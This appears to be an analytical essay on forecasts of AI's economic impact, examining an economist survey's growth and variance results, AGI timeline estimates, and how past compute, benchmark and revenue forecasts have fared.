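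The growth forecasts in the table are conditional, meaning respondents assumed the scenario would happen. Respondents also gave unconditional forecasts, which assumed no particular scenario. Economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress, but their median unconditional forecast was growth of 2.5% a year. Weighting the conditional forecasts by the scenario probabilities gives the same 2.5%, because economists think even rapid progress would add only about a percentage point to growth.

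The paper's "2030" forecasts cover average growth from 2025 to 2029, a period that ends a year before the date the scenarios describe. Even someone who expects AI to transform the economy could therefore forecast modest growth for those years. The forecasts for 2045 to 2049 better show what respondents think capable AI would do.

| Group | Growth 2045–2049, unconditional | Growth 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
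|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Karger and colleagues report that economists most often cited slow adoption in their written explanations, comparing AI with electrification, cars and personal computers. The economists also expected an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains. Their forecasts still include some benefit from AI. Eight of nine government and private forecasts for the late 2020s are between 1.9% and 2.1%, about what economists expect if AI progress is slow.

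The probability of slow progress already looks too high, at least for software. In March 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, on METR's tasks. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of one-day jobs almost five years later. But METR's tasks are better specified than most freelance work, and the scenarios also cover robots and other kinds of work where progress may be slower.

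### Disagreement about effects and about pace

Karger and colleagues asked whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's forecasts, pooled the distributions and divided the variance in forecast growth for 2025 to 2029 into four parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
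| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Differences between economists over growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Differences between economists over which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects therefore contributes over 50 times as much variance as disagreement about the pace of AI. The pooled forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points. Also expressed as standard deviations, disagreement about effects amounts to 0.6 points and disagreement about pace to less than 0.1. Most of the variance comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts.

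Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) predicts that the survey will remain the best set of estimates for some time. It quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. Almost all of that 5.2% comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, so the summary overstates how much economists disagree about pace.

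The result depends on economists expecting modest effects. If a scenario has probability p and raises growth by d percentage points, uncertainty about whether it will happen contributes this much variance:

p × (1 − p) × d²

A 14% chance of rapid progress that adds one point contributes 0.12 to the variance, about 5% of the total of 2.23. If rapid progress added ten points instead, it would contribute 12, far more than the survey's total variance. People who expect explosive growth from very capable AI therefore have good reason to argue about when such AI will arrive.

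The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecasts. It therefore counts disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. A rough correction, using the spread in economists' probabilities for the slow scenario and the 0.6-point gap in growth, raises the share from disagreement about pace to about 2%, still far below the share from disagreement about effects.

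The researchers excluded the answers of 11 to 21% of economists, depending on the question, because their unconditional forecasts and their forecasts for the rapid scenario together implied an impossible distribution for the other scenarios.

### Whether respondents accepted the rapid scenario

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. Growth of 3.5% two decades later is hard to reconcile with those capabilities unless something keeps firms from using the technology. Epoch AI's growth model predicts 12% world growth once AI does 40% of tasks, even with several obstacles added.

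In the blog post *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part in the forecast, suggests that many respondents may have assumed AI would stop improving soon after 2030. Bayesian Investor argues that AI capable of replacing workers would have an effect similar to rapid population growth, and sees no sign that other respondents considered this. The post also objects to separating AI capabilities from adoption in long-range forecasts, because highly capable AI could run new companies that replace slow adopters, which would speed up adoption as AI improved.

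Answers to a less prominent survey question support this suspicion. Under the rapid scenario, economists expected people to use generative AI for 62% of working hours in 2050. That leaves 38% of hours without it, 20 years after AI had become better than people at most tasks and no more expensive. Regulation or a preference for human service could explain part of this, but the forecast implies either extremely slow adoption or a much weaker version of the scenario than the survey described.

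The blog post's author is an outlier, however, giving rapid progress a 49% probability, the highest of any superforecaster. In a related survey, the author forecast US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The post concludes that many of the survey's forecasts are probably too cautious by a factor of about ten, but this relies on the author's own view of how the economy would respond. The history of electricity and computers supports economists' reasons for expecting delays.

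The sample may also be biased. The researchers listed 2,209 AI industry professionals before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. Those who expected the largest effects may have been least willing to spend eight hours on it. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical growth figures shown beside the questions. In February 2026, another panel gave rapid progress a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts, so expecting faster AI progress may not be enough to change those forecasts.

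Forecasters can expect modest growth and still expect large benefits that GDP measures poorly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow.

### Forecast dates for advanced AI

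Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to beyond 2050, partly because they refer to different events. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, gives one of the earliest dates. In its computing supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the leading company runs about a million copies of superintelligent AI by the end of 2027.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has separate questions for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, one system must pass a short list of tests, including a conversation test and an Atari game. The "first general AI system" question has harder tests, such as assembling a model car from instructions. The dates below are from the site's July 2026 question list.

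The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) examines when most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dean, April 2025 | A million copies of superintelligent AI at one company | End of 2027, in the scenario |
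| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI can do all remote work | About 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median forecast for the chance of that is 80%. Combining this figure with the dates gives a roughly 40% probability of AGI by 2050, so without the condition, the median date would be later than 2050.

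Autom

ation of all remote work is the closest of these events to an economic change. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expected it to take about 20 years, with a 30% chance of it happening within ten. No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so he considers which other trend to extrapolate. Labor's share of US income has changed so slowly that extending its trend would put automation a century or more away. He prefers Nvidia's revenue because it is public and covers purchases by many AI companies.

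Erdil first estimates how much revenue full automation would produce. Labor receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the world gives $30 trillion, which he lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. The date then depends on how Nvidia's revenue grows:

- At a constant percentage rate, it reaches $20 trillion in seven to eight years.
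- At a constant dollar rate of $20 billion more annualized revenue each quarter, it takes centuries.
- If the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, it takes decades.

He chose the last of these because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled about once a year during the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.

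Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed so far. Its quarterly revenue reached $96.2 billion in July 2026, up 106% in a year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). Annualized revenue therefore grew by about $50 billion each quarter, which is two and a half times the linear rate and close to the annual doubling that the shortest estimate requires. One strong year cannot rule out a later slowdown, but a forecast made today should start from a higher level and give less weight to the possibility that the slowdown has already begun.

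Erdil's other evidence has held up better. He estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and noted that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, despite much better models. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $30 billion and about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, or again about $10,000 each. Their revenue had therefore grown mainly because they had more chips.

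### The record on compute

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. At that pace, it would have grown about 270,000x between GPT-3 in May 2020 and Grok 4 in July 2025. It actually grew about 1,600x. OpenAI was measuring past growth and did not promise that the pace would last, but a forecaster who extended the trend would have overestimated growth by a factor of about 170.

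Later trends were more reliable. Epoch AI says that extending the 2020 trend would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy, but this depends on which 2020 trend the forecaster chose. Extending the 3.2x annual growth for the broader group of notable models from GPT-3 gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2024, almost exactly the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, released that month. The 6.9x growth for the ten largest models would have seemed a more natural basis for predicting the largest run, but it gives about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 25 times too much.

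Dean forecast that the total computing power of the world's AI chips would grow 2.25x a year, with the number of chips growing 1.65x and their performance 1.35x.

| End of year | Dean's forecast, H100-equivalents | Epoch AI's estimate or projection from recent sales growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5.3 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 16 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 43 million (projection) |
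| 2027 | 100 million | 109 million (projection) |

The 2025 forecast was close partly because two errors canceled. Dean's starting figure was about 60% higher than Epoch AI's, but he expected the stock to grow 2.1x during 2025, and it tripled. Epoch AI also doesn't count chips until a quarter after their sale. Without that delay, its 2025 figure would be at least 20 million, so Dean's forecast could be slightly high or slightly low.

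Chip supply is relatively easy to forecast a year or two ahead because manufacturers announce their factory plans and customers place orders early. Dean said that public data informed his chip forecasts, while his later sections on how companies would use the chips depended much more on the AI 2027 scenario. He expected wafer shortages to slow growth in chip production to about 1.25x a year after 2027, so even this successful forecast doesn't support extending the trend unchanged to 2031.

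### The record on capabilities

*AI in 2030* predicted progress on several benchmarks by fitting S-shaped curves to the best scores over time. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. The best score was about 70% at the time of the forecast, and Epoch AI expected models to solve the benchmark in 2026. It thought they might solve FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as early as 2027.

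The SWE-bench prediction has become impossible to score fairly. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of those problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Frontier models had also seen some of the problems during training. Because faulty tests lower scores and prior exposure raises them, the score alone can't show when models mastered the underlying task.

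AI models improved on FrontierMath faster than expected. In July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the benchmark's hardest tier. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version that month, then solved the one problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so early scores may have understated what models could do.

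Time horizons, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, have also grown faster than the trend predicted. *AI in 2030* cites growth of 3.3x a year. At that rate, the time horizon would have risen from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025 to about 7 hours by March 2026. METR measured 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, over twice that projection. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimates a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, or growth of 6x to 8x a year.

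Experts have made similar errors. In 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao called FrontierMath's hardest problems extremely challenging and thought that solving them in the near term would take an expert, or someone like a graduate student working with AI and other software. Two years later, models were solving nearly all of the hardest tier without such help, although Epoch AI had added that tier after he spoke. The Forecasting Research Institute has also concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

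These results are poor evidence that compute caused the improvement. Epoch AI's curves relate scores to dates, not compute, so the extrapolations would have been just as accurate if better data, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning had caused it. The record also overrepresents abilities that were already improving, since Epoch AI could extrapolate a benchmark only after models had made some progress on it.

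### Economic forecasts that can be checked

Spending and revenue have grown faster than forecasters expected. *AI in 2030* used a trend in which frontier AI companies' revenue tripled each year. At that rate from the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate would have been under $40 billion by August 2026, but it was $105 billion. Dean expected the leading company's revenue to reach $50 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's was already running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter.

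*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) reports that in March 2023 Goldman Sachs thought US investment in AI might approach 1% of GDP by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capital expenditure is approaching 1% of world output in 2026. The share of GDP must be higher in the US, because American companies do most of the spending, much of it at home.

Nobody can yet score the growth forecasts in the same way. In Cunningham's table, Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected 2.8. Acemoglu (2024) cites a McKinsey estimate of 3 to 4 points a year through 2040, which he considered far too confident. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the full range of forecasts at 0.1 to 30 points a year over the next decade.

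US GDP grew 2.2% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, well below what an immediate boost of 3 to 4 points would have produced. But McKinsey's forecast runs to 2040 and may assume that most of the gains arrive late. It is also too early to say that the low forecasts were right, because the statistics so far would look almost the same if a larger effect were delayed.

The labor market may provide a clearer test, because forecasts of unemployment by 2030 barely overlap. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5% in 2030, or 6% with rapid AI progress.

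Early evidence on jobs is mixed. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish researchers found a similar decline among young workers, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI, so other changes in the economy may explain part of the decline.

### Why success with compute does not carry over

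A forecaster can check a compute trend against dozens of models within a few years. Growth statistics provide far fewer observations, and their ordinary variation can hide even a large effect of AI. Judging by the survey's forecast distributions, one growth result would settle little. If economists' pooled forecasts are approximated by bell curves with the same means and standard deviations, average growth of 3.3% from 2025 to 2029, exactly what economists predict for the rapid scenario, would be about equally likely with and without rapid AI progress. Growth of 5% would be only about 3.6 times as likely with rapid progress as without it.

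Past technologies offer few comparisons. Economists most often cite electrification and computers, which spread under different conditions. Both involved long delays, which makes a delay for AI more likely, but two cases are too few to establish how long it would last or whether AI could shorten it by reorganizing work itself.

Trends can also change when the process behind them changes. Growth in training compute slowed after 2018 once developers needed large dedicated clusters, and time horizons began growing faster after 2024 as reasoning models arrived. Both changes were hard to predict from a line fitted to earlier data. The economic forecast involves a larger change, from AI that helps people with tasks to AI that replaces those people, so data from the first stage may be of little use for predicting growth in the second.

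Even an accurate forecast of benchmark scores does not show how much AI will help with real work. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified involve changes to one or two files, and each comes with an automatic check. *AI in 2030* cites a review of seven studies of AI's effect on programmers. Six found gains of 20 to 70%, but the seventh, which was the most rigorous, found that AI made experienced developers 20% slower. Models were solving about 70% of SWE-bench Verified at the time, so a high score did not guarantee a gain in all professional work.

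Errors at different steps can also reinforce one another. Suppose a forecast multiplies five quantities, such as compute growth and the share of tasks that firms automate, and the typical error in each is a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the combined error is typically a factor of about 4.7 (2^√5). If they all go in the same direction, the combined error is a factor of 32 (2⁵).

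AI revenue helps pay for later training runs, so a forecast that overestimates or underestimates adoption is likely to err in the same direction on the other steps.
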